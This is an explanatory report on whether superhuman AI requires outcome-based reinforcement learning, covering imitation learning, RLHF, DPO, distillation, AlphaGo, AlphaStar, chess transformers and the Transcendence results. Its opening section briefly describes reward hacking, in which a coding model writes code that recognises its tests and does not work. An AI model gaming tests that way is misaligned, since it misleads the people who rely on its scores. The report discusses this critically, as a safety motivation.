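# Does superhuman AI require outcome-based reinforcement learning, and can developers afford to avoid it?

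## What is the claim, and which training methods count as RL-free?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by scoring its actions and adjusting it slightly to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In outcome-based RL, the score depends on the final result, such as a won game or a correct answer, and not on the steps that led to it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, use outcome-based RL to make them better at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results.

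Many people who work on AI safety distrust outcome-based RL because a score is only a proxy for what the designers wanted. A model can earn a high score in a way they did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model that gets credit for passing tests may write code that recognises the tests instead of code that works. Many safety proposals therefore avoid outcome-based RL and rely on imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict or reproduce what a demonstrator did, or on other training from fixed datasets. The standard objection is that an imitator stays near the level of the people it learned from, so developers who avoid outcome-based RL will fall behind those who use it, and their safer method will not protect anyone.

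### Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It produces text by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating. In pretraining, the developer runs the model through a huge amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz.

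Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with suitable responses, written by people or other models, and continue training with the same objective as in pretraining, usually computing the loss only on the response tokens. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation learning, since the model learns to imitate whoever wrote the web pages and the sample responses.

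In the RL stage, the model writes its own responses and learns from their scores. RL from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of responses. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer, then uses its predictions as scores to train the language model. RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to add the primes below 20, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. The model usually writes a chain of thought before answering, sometimes thousands of tokens long, but a simple answer-checker scores only the final answer.

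Imitation minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

RL maximises the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

In both formulas, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the model with those weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. In the loss, $x$ is a prompt (empty in pretraining), $y$ is a text of $T$ tokens from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The logarithm is zero when the model gave the demonstrator's token a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches 0. Because of the minus sign, the loss is higher the worse the model predicted the demonstrator. In the expected reward, $\tau$ is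 a trajectory (the full record of one attempt), $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Language-model training often reduces this sum to a single term by treating the prompt as the situation and the entire response as one action, which gets one score $r(x,y)$.

The main difference is what each objective averages over, shown by the subscripts under $\mathbb{E}$. Imitation averages over text that exists before training begins, while RL averages over the model's own attempts, so its data change whenever the model does. The objectives also have different optima. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces the demonstrators' distribution, errors included, while expected reward is highest for whatever behaviour scores best, even if no demonstrator behaved that way.

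No dataset contains that best behaviour, so RL has to find it by trial. The basic update, the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. In words: sample a response, then make it more probable in proportion to its reward. Many practical algorithms sample several responses to the same prompt and score each against the group's average, so that the worse ones become less probable. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert reports that many developers for this reason keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

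RLHF usually penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, because optimising hard against an imperfect reward model makes the output worse. Many developers of reasoning models (models trained with RLVR to write long chains of thought) later removed this penalty, because checkable rewards proved less prone to that problem and longer runs benefited from exploring more widely.

### Three choices that the word "RL" runs together

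Disputes over whether a method "is RL" tend to mix up three choices that a developer can make separately: whose attempts the model learns from, what the score measures, and how long a stretch of behaviour the score covers.

Online training uses attempts that the current model makes during training, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. Researchers often call data from the model itself "on-policy" and data from elsewhere "off-policy", though Lambert notes that work on preference training also uses "on-policy" for samples from a slightly earlier version of the model. The difference matters because a model trained offline can encounter situations that its dataset never covered. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post by an AI company, compares offline imitation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose superb moves occur in positions that a novice rarely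 reaches. If the imitator makes an early mistake of a kind the demonstrator never made, it can move further and further from anything in its data. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this weakness by its established name, exposure bias.

The score can measure the result, the quality of each step, or resemblance to a demonstrator. Scoring the result gives little information about which steps were right or wrong. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a model that incorrectly answers 21 to a mathematics problem, where the outcome score does not show whether the error was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic. Scoring resemblance provides a signal at every token, but always pushes the model toward the demonstrator. Process-based supervision scores each step by whether an overseer approves of it, without using the eventual result. Not all step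 scores are process-based in this sense, because developers can also produce them from outcomes, by letting the model continue from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

The remaining choice is the horizon, or how much of the model's output each training signal covers. In cross-entropy training, the data supply a separate target for every token. In RLHF, one score normally covers one response. In RLVR for agents, which are models that edit files and run programs on their own, one score may cover hundreds of actions, and an early action can become more probable because of what happened at the end. Training over a long horizon can therefore reinforce steps that look pointless or objectionable when they occur, which is partly why it is attractive for improving capability and also why it raises safety concerns.

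Two more methods belong on the map. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, uses the same comparisons between responses as RLHF but needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, so that $s(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that response. The DPO loss is

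$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y^{+}) - s(y^{-})\,]\big)\Big]$$

where $y^{+}$ is the response people chose, $y^{-}$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how tightly the method ties the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The average runs over a dataset, as in imitation, yet the method also learns from an example of what to avoid.

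Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher generates the training text in advance. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token.

RL-free training here means training without an online loop that rewards the model's own attempts. The table shows which methods meet this definition in their usual form.

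| Method | Whose attempts | What the score measures | Horizon | RL-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Fixed text by people or other models | Resemblance to the text | One token | Yes |
| Distillation on fixed outputs | The teacher's | Resemblance to the teacher | One token | Yes |
| DPO | A fixed set of response pairs | Which response people preferred | One response | Yes |
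| On-policy distillation | The model's own | Resemblance to the teacher | Usually one token | No, but it uses no outcomes |
| Process-based supervision in an RL loop | The model's own | An overseer's approval of each step | One step, or a sum over steps | No, but it uses no outcomes |
| RLHF | The model's own | Predicted human preference | One response | No |
| RLVR | The model's own | A checked final result | A whole solution or task | No |

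RLHF is outcome-based only in the weak sense that it scores the finished response. The score predicts approval and does not test whether anything worked. On-policy distillation runs on RL software but does not reward results. Thinking Machines Lab sets its discount factor to zero, so each token is credited only for how closely it matches what the teacher would have written. A method's name does not always show whether it is RL-free. "Online DPO" keeps the DPO loss but applies it to fresh samples from the current model, so it does not count as RL-free.

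Rejection sampling is a borderline case. A developer samples many attempts from a model, keeps the successful ones and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, but with rewards of 1 and 0, the policy gradient above also only raises the probability of successes, so many rounds of this imitation come close to outcome-based RL. Distillation is similarly ambiguous, since a student model may be trained without rewards on the outputs of a teacher that gained its skill through RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning and RL to build its R1 reasoning model. By Lambert's account, it fine-tuned on samples from an earlier RL-trained model, ran large-scale RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, some of them filtered from the resulting model's outputs, and finished with more RL. "RL-free" can describe a single training run or everything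 that went into it, and a run often qualifies in the first sense but not the second.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Suppose a model learns to diagnose illness from the case notes of a hundred doctors. People might call it superhuman if it is more accurate than the average doctor among them, only if it beats the best of them, or only if it makes a discovery by recognising a disease, or a sign of one, that none of them knew. Beating the best doctor entails beating the average one. Discovery requires neither, since a model could make a discovery and still be a mediocre diagnostician.

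None of the three meanings of "superhuman" includes speed or price. A model that only matched the average doctor, but answered in seconds and at almost no cost, would not count as superhuman, though it would be worth a lot commercially.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against RL-free training then runs as follows.

1. A model that learns only by imitation performs at or near the level of its demonstrators. This claimed limit is the imitation ceiling.
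2. Only training that optimises results on the model's own attempts lifts the ceiling.
3. Developers who keep their training RL-free therefore fall behind developers who do not.
4. A safety method whose users fall behind protects nobody, because the most capable systems then come from developers who did not use it.

The meaning of the imitation ceiling depends on the meaning of "superhuman". A limit at the level of the average demonstrator would be severe, but if the limit ruled out only discovery, a model could still be better than any single expert. The word "only" in premise 2 means that RL works and that no substitute does. Premise 3 depends on the size of the gap and on what customers pay for, and premise 4 depends on how developers and governments respond to one another.

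Some alignment researchers have pressed the opening premises since about 2020, on the ground that tasks such as building a company around an idea nobody has tried leave no examples to imitate. Advocates of safety pretraining, who would label good and bad behaviour in the training text and then ask the model for the good kind, resist them and hold that ordinary training on labelled examples could match the output of an RL run. On the competitive half of the argument, Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, treats the prospect of unaligned AIs outcompeting aligned ones as a problem for safety proposals in general. (An aligned system is one that tries to do what its designers or users intend.)

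What a developer gives up is usually called the alignment tax. The EA Forum's entry on the term defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The earliest use listed in Wiktionary is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The tax can be lost capability, extra money or extra time, which matches how Kokotajlo divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. A method could do well on one of these and badly on another, for instance by reaching the same performance a year later.

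LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry describes a range from no tax, where an aligned system loses nothing, to a maximum tax, where alignment makes it useless, and puts the likely tax somewhere in between. Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax and reducing it by making safer methods more capable. Developers might accept it if someone persuades them, or if they coordinate so that none falls behind by doing so. In these terms, premises 1 to 3 are the claim that avoiding outcome-based RL carries a heavy tax that no better technique will lower, and premise 4 is the assumption that too few developers will accept it.

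## What do AlphaGo and later game-playing systems show about surpassing human play?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, with about 250 legal moves in a typical position. Chess programs had been beating the best humans for years, but Go programs still played like strong amateurs until October 2015, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate human players and then used RL to surpass them, which appears to fit the first two premises. But DeepMind also measured the program's parts separately and found that looking ahead during play mattered at least as much as either kind of training.

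### What each part of AlphaGo contributed

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) built AlphaGo in stages, which they describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a neural network to predict human moves, using about 29 million positions from games between strong online players (ranked 6 to 9 dan). On positions it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

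DeepMind then copied this imitation network and trained the copy with outcome-based RL. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing during the game. The policy gradient update made every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. After a day of training and about 1.3 million games, the RL network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. The two networks had the same structure and neither looked ahead, so the difference came from RL.

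In matches, however, AlphaGo chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of short continuations from the current position. The search took move suggestions from a network trained on human games, not from the RL network. Each simulation follows moves that have scored well so far, or to which this network gives a high probability, until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The program estimates who is winning there and uses that estimate to update the scores of the moves that led to it. When time runs out, it plays the move it has explored most often.

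AlphaGo averaged two such estimates. One came from a rollout, in which a small, fast predictor of human moves played the game out to the end. The other came from a value network, which DeepMind trained to predict the winner, using 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the RL network had played against itself. An earlier attempt to train the value network on human games failed because the network memorised the results of individual games.

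RL therefore contributed to the finished program only through the value network. The imitation network was a weaker player than the RL network but worked better for suggesting moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues suspect this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL trains the network to favor the single best one.

The table gives the strength of different versions in Elo points. A player rated 230 points above its opponent wins about 79% of games. Each version had five seconds per move.

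| Version of AlphaGo | Part that depended on RL | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network alone, no search | None | 1,517 |
| Search with imitation network and rollouts | None | 2,416 |
| Search with imitation network and value network | Value network | 2,177 |
| Search with value network and rollouts, and a simpler move predictor | Value network | 2,077 |
| Search with imitation network, value network and rollouts | Value network | 2,890 |
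| The same, on many machines | Value network | 3,140 |

On its own, the imitation network was weaker than the human players it learned from, who were all ranked at least 6 dan. Its rating falls between those of two other programs, Pachi (1,298, ranked 2 dan) and Zen (1,888, ranked 6 dan). The comparison with humans is a little unfair because they, unlike the network, could think ahead before moving.

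The second row fits least well with the claim that only RL can raise the limit on performance. That version learned everything from human games, yet with search it was almost 500 points stronger than Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the tournament (1,929). Adding the value network brought another 474 points, and the new version won 95% of its games against the old one. This made single-machine AlphaGo about as strong as Fan Hui, who is rated 2,908 on the same scale. With the networks unchanged, going from one search thread to 40 also raised the rating from 2,203 to 2,890.

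### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started from random play, knowing only the rules. For each position, a single network produced a set of move probabilities $p$ and a prediction $v$ of the result, where 1 means a win for the player to move and −1 a loss. Training repeated four steps.

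1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 search simulations guided by the network. The number of times the search visits each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favours much stronger moves than $p$ does.
2. The program chooses its moves according to $\pi$, with some added randomness so that the games vary, and plays to the end. The rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
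3. The training software adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ on positions from the latest 500,000 games, so as to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces it and generates the next 25,000 games, in which better guidance makes the search stronger too.

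The first term of the loss trains the network to predict the winner. The middle term, a sum over every legal move $a$, is the cross-entropy loss used in imitation learning, but its target is the search's probabilities instead of a human's move. The last term, with the small constant $c$, only keeps the weights from growing too large.

So the part of the network that proposes moves never receives a reward. It learns by imitating the same network when that network has time to search. Researchers call this expert iteration. The network alone is a fast player that learns to copy a slower, stronger one, the network plus search. As the fast player improves, it makes the slow one stronger too. A fixed demonstrator would limit how much the imitator could improve, but here the two improve together. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues mention earlier work on Atari video games that trained a network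 to imitate a search without then using the network to improve the search.

The whole process still depends on game results, which train the value estimate and score any finished game that the search reaches. Without them, the search would have no basis for ranking moves. Because these results come from the program's own attempts, the loop is not RL-free. It resembles the repeated rejection sampling described earlier, but search provides a better example to copy at every move, whereas rejection sampling only keeps or discards whole attempts.

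After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to nil. DeepMind then trained a larger network for about 40 days on 29 million games. The larger network won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero also counts as superhuman in the sense of discovery, because it worked out standard corner sequences for itself and later shifted towards variations that professionals had not known.

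The 100–0 result overstates what dropping human data achieved, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. When it trained the old and new designs on the same fixed set of self-play games, one change added over 600 Elo points and another added around 600 more. In a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games and gave it the same kind of search. This human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in a collection of professional games, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of those professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

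Predicting human moves and playing well are different skills, and a network trained to predict uses some of its capacity to learn human habits that don't win games. However, the training games came from amateurs. A network trained on professional games might have done better, though it would have had far fewer games to learn from.

AlphaGo Master also surpassed human play, even though it began by imitating human games. It then trained with the same RL algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind soon generalised this algorithm as AlphaZero, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applies to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go.

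### StarCraft, where RL needed human examples

Starting from random play is much harder in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army in real time. Each side sees only part of the map, a match involves thousands of actions, and there are roughly $10^{26}$ possible choices at every step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind system tested against human players before and after RL.

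The imitation-only version of AlphaStar was trained on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, and then on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. Its average rating was 3,699, which placed it above 84% of players on the game's public ladder, but near the bottom of the first group it was trained to imitate and far below the second. After 44 days of RL, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, with ratings between 5,835 and 6,275 depending on which of the game's three factions it played.

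This large gain is strong evidence that AlphaStar could become much better than imitation had made it. But it does not show that AlphaStar could beat the best humans. The ranking covered about 90,000 players, so up to 180 could have been better than AlphaStar even though it ranked above 99.8% of them. In the terms used earlier, AlphaStar was superhuman only relative to the average player.

RL also depended on imitation throughout. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground troops will lose at first if it tries building aircraft, because it cannot use them, and RL will teach it to stop building them. It would have to make a long series of correct decisions by chance before aircraft helped it win. DeepMind therefore started every agent from the imitation network, penalised it for drifting too far from human play, and sometimes rewarded it for following the order in which a human player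 had built things. Vinyals and colleagues describe human data as "critical" to good performance from RL.

Ordinary self-play also struggled because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that only learns to beat its latest opponent may go round the circle without improving. To address this, DeepMind trained a league of agents, including some whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the main agents. The main agents also had to keep beating old opponents. The league eventually produced nearly 900 distinct players.

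### Grandmaster chess by supervised learning

Chess, by contrast, has a strong player trained without any RL of its own. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. They had Stockfish 16, a chess engine far stronger than any human, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They used the resulting labelled examples, about 15 billion in total, to train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead.

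The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. When several moves all seemed certain to win, it tended to switch between plans without finishing the game, so in those positions the program played Stockfish's choice. Its rating against bots was only 2,299, possibly because bots do not resign lost positions and are better at punishing occasional tactical mistakes.

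The network was given positions from human games, but it learned from its teacher, Stockfish, rather than from human moves. In a tournament among programs, it scored 2,299, while Stockfish scored 2,711 with the same thinking time it had used to label the data. Ruoss and colleagues say that the method needs a strong teacher and "is unlikely to significantly outperform" it. Imitation can produce a player stronger than nearly every human, but someone must first have built a superhuman player to imitate. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) also relies on Stockfish 16 as the teacher, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) relies on Stockfish 17. These results do not settle whether a chess model trained on weak players can beat them.

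As the teacher, Stockfish also supplied more information than a human demonstrator would, because it rated every legal move in a position, including the bad ones, while a recorded game shows only the move played. A smaller network trained on these ratings solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, compared with 65.7% when trained only on Stockfish's preferred moves. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the number of examples, since a position has only one preferred move but about 30 legal ones. A follow-up test with equal amounts of data largely supported this explanation.

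Comparisons with RL-trained chess networks are mixed. Without search, AlphaZero's value network scored 1,992 in the tournament, well below the supervised transformer, but the value network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, scored 2,418. With search, AlphaZero reached 2,470. On puzzles alone, *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that changing the loss function was enough for a transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates to match what AlphaZero achieves with search. These comparisons are not controlled tests of RL against supervised learning, because the networks differ in size and design. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on Leela's newer networks, also notes that Ruoss and colleagues were trying to distil a search algorithm, not to build the strongest player.

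### Do the lessons carry over to language models?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his research on RL, think the pattern will repeat outside games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they credit training on human data with language models' wide range of abilities, but they expect the next generation of AI agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

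The essay continues a 2019 argument of Sutton's called "the bitter lesson". As The Decoder summarises it in *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the biggest advances have come from machines that use massive computing power and little built-in knowledge to improve themselves, and attempts to build in human intuition eventually do worse. AlphaGo Zero is an excellent example. AlphaStar fits less well, because its RL worked only when human examples guided it.

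Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, now plans to go further than the essay's "mostly" by using RL with no pretraining and no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is an investor in the company, and its page describes an ambition rather than a result.

The usual reply is that games suit RL unusually well. A program can simulate them exactly. AlphaGo Zero tried out 1,600 continuations before every move, and each simulated move changed the board just as it would in a real game. Agents can also practise almost without limit. DeepMind ran 16,000 simultaneous StarCraft matches for each of the 12 agents it was training, or about 190,000 in total. An agent learning to run a company or test a drug has no exact simulation to practise on, and may wait months to find out whether one decision worked.

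Games are also easy to score, and the result is beyond dispute. Go required some care, because the scoring rules people use can be ambiguous if play stops before the players have settled who owns which territory. DeepMind had to train AlphaGo Zero with stricter rules that a program could always apply. Nobody has a comparable rule for scoring a legal brief or a business plan, and a score based on someone's opinion brings back the problem of reward hacking.

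Self-play has two more advantages. Even two players choosing moves at random will finish a game of Go with a winner, so the system can start learning from the first game. A language model that wrote random words would practically never produce a correct proof, so RL would have nothing to reinforce. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, which keeps the games challenging without making them hopeless. Developers of reasoning models have to filter problems by difficulty to get the same effect.

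The reply has limits. AlphaStar did not search ahead with a simulator and could not see the whole map, so RL does not need perfect foresight or perfect information, although AlphaStar did need a great many practice matches. Some language tasks are also fairly close to games, because a program can check formal proofs or test code millions of times. Silver and Sutton's analogy is therefore strongest in mathematics and coding, two of the three fields they name. It is weaker in experimental science, where results are reliable but often slow and expensive to obtain.

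The game results support a narrower claim than premise 2. Outcome-based RL was enough to surpass the best humans at Go, and in both Go and StarCraft it produced much stronger players than imitation of human moves did. But chess shows that a system can become superhuman without being rewarded for the results of its own attempts. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined search with a handcrafted way of evaluating positions and did not learn by self-play. Its method also relied on an exact simulator, so it gives developers of language models no ready-made alternative to RL.

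## Can a model trained only to imitate people outperform them?

A model that learns only from people has no superhuman teacher like Stockfish to copy, and it is usually expected to do no better than they do. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, states that imitation learning mainly aims to reproduce an expert's behaviour, not to find better strategies, though it also covers some methods that try to improve on a flawed expert.

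Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly cannot beat the best of them. They also show that a model that departs from the demonstrators' behaviour in one simple way sometimes can.

### Why a perfect imitator only matches the average

Suppose there are $k$ demonstrators who all face the same kinds of situation. Each time a situation $x$ comes up, one of them, picked at random, gives a response $y$, and the pair goes into the training data. Write $f_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that demonstrator $i$ gives that response. A perfect imitator reproduces the distribution of these data, which is the demonstrators' average:

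$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Now let $R(f)$ be the average reward that someone responding according to $f$ would earn. The reward only measures performance and plays no part in training. Since the imitator acts like each demonstrator an equal share of the time, it also earns the average of their rewards:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

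This is Proposition 1 in *Transcendence*, the exact form of the imitation ceiling. If three doctors diagnose 60%, 70% and 80% of cases correctly, a perfect imitator of all three gets 70%. That only equals the average doctor, so the imitator is not superhuman even in the weakest of the three senses. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, so a bigger network or dataset would not help.

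### How a lower temperature turns imitation into a vote

The ceiling applies to a model that draws its responses with exactly the probabilities it has learned. Users of language models often change those probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. The usual rule raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

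A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already most likely, and as the temperature approaches 0 the model always gives its most probable response.

Suppose a chess player finds the best move 60% of the time and plays each of four worse moves 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator does the same. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 for the best move and 0.01 for each of the others, so the best move's share rises to 0.36 out of 0.40, or 90%. At 0 it is 100%, and the model no longer reproduces the player's mistakes, even though it has learned nothing more about chess.

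The same calculation goes wrong if the move the player chooses most often is a mistake, for example if they choose a tempting blunder 60% of the time and the best move only 10%.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move when it is the favourite | Chance of the best move when a blunder is the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

When a model imitates several demonstrators, sampling at a low temperature works like an election in which each demonstrator divides one vote among the possible responses. By Proposition 2, sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always choosing the response with the most votes does. Propositions 3 and 4 give two cases where both do.

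Proposition 3 concerns a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes responds at random. The player above fits this description, since choosing the best move half the time and picking at random among all five moves the other half produces the 60% and 10% figures.

In Proposition 4, each demonstrator is perfect in some situations and guesses in the rest. Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings, another always finds it in endgames, and each guesses among five moves in the other phase. Each player is then right 60% of the time on average across the two phases. In an opening, the first player always chooses the best move and the second chooses it 20% of the time, so a model that imitates both equally gives it a probability of 60%. The same is true in endgames, with the roles reversed. At a temperature of 0, the model plays both phases perfectly, which neither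 player can do, because it always chooses the most probable move.

The margin shrinks as expertise becomes rarer. With 100 players who each understand a different 1% of positions, the best move gets 20.8% of the vote and each of the other four gets 19.8%. A model with unlimited data would still choose the best move, but a real one could easily rank another move above it.

### Chess models trained on weak players

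Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with a collection of about a billion Lichess games played between January and October 2023. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of a game one character at a time. The text included the moves and the final result, but not the players' ratings, a picture of the board or the rules. The first model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. Each then played 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

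The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. They did not surpass their demonstrators at a temperature of 1, as Proposition 1 predicts. The third model did not surpass its demonstrators at any temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. When the temperature went from 1 to 0.001, Stockfish's estimate of the first model's chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player often plays sensibly for most of a game and then loses it with one blunder. If different players make different blunders, the model is unlikely to choose any of them at low temperature, because few players make the same one.

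This would also explain the failure of the third model. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but the same apparently isn't true of a player rated 1,500 and a stronger one. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly human moves were spread in positions that came up more than 100 times. The moves were most varied in the games of players rated up to 1,000 and least varied in the games of players rated up to 1,500. The test is rough because it compares only three datasets, and the common positions come mainly from openings and endgames. Moves can also vary because several are equally good, rather than because players are making different mistakes.

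Smaller experiments on other tasks were consistent with the theory. In an artificial classification problem, the model outperformed all five demonstrators when they made different errors and the temperature was low. Language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures, but that experiment did not compare them with the people who wrote their training data.

A model trained only to imitate people can therefore outperform every one of them without any reward for results. But a chess rating of about 1,500 is far below grandmaster level, and the model no longer outperformed the players it imitated when they were rated that high. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert could not.

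### Specialists and combined knowledge

Proposition 1 assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to respond to every situation, but lawyers write most of the text about law, and doctors write most of the text about medicine.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of medical ones, while a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each gets 70%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject and 20% on the other's, a perfect imitator gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% on both subjects. It beats both of them on the test as a whole, sampling at a temperature of 1 with no voting. If each wrote half of the text on each subject, the imitator would get 70%, the same as they do.

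Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this route skill selection. For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, they prove that it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is demonstrator $a$'s expected reward in situation $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the text about $x$ that $a$ wrote. In words, whoever is better at something must tend to write more about it. Selection can work even when most people share the same misconception, so long as the people who write about the subject do not.

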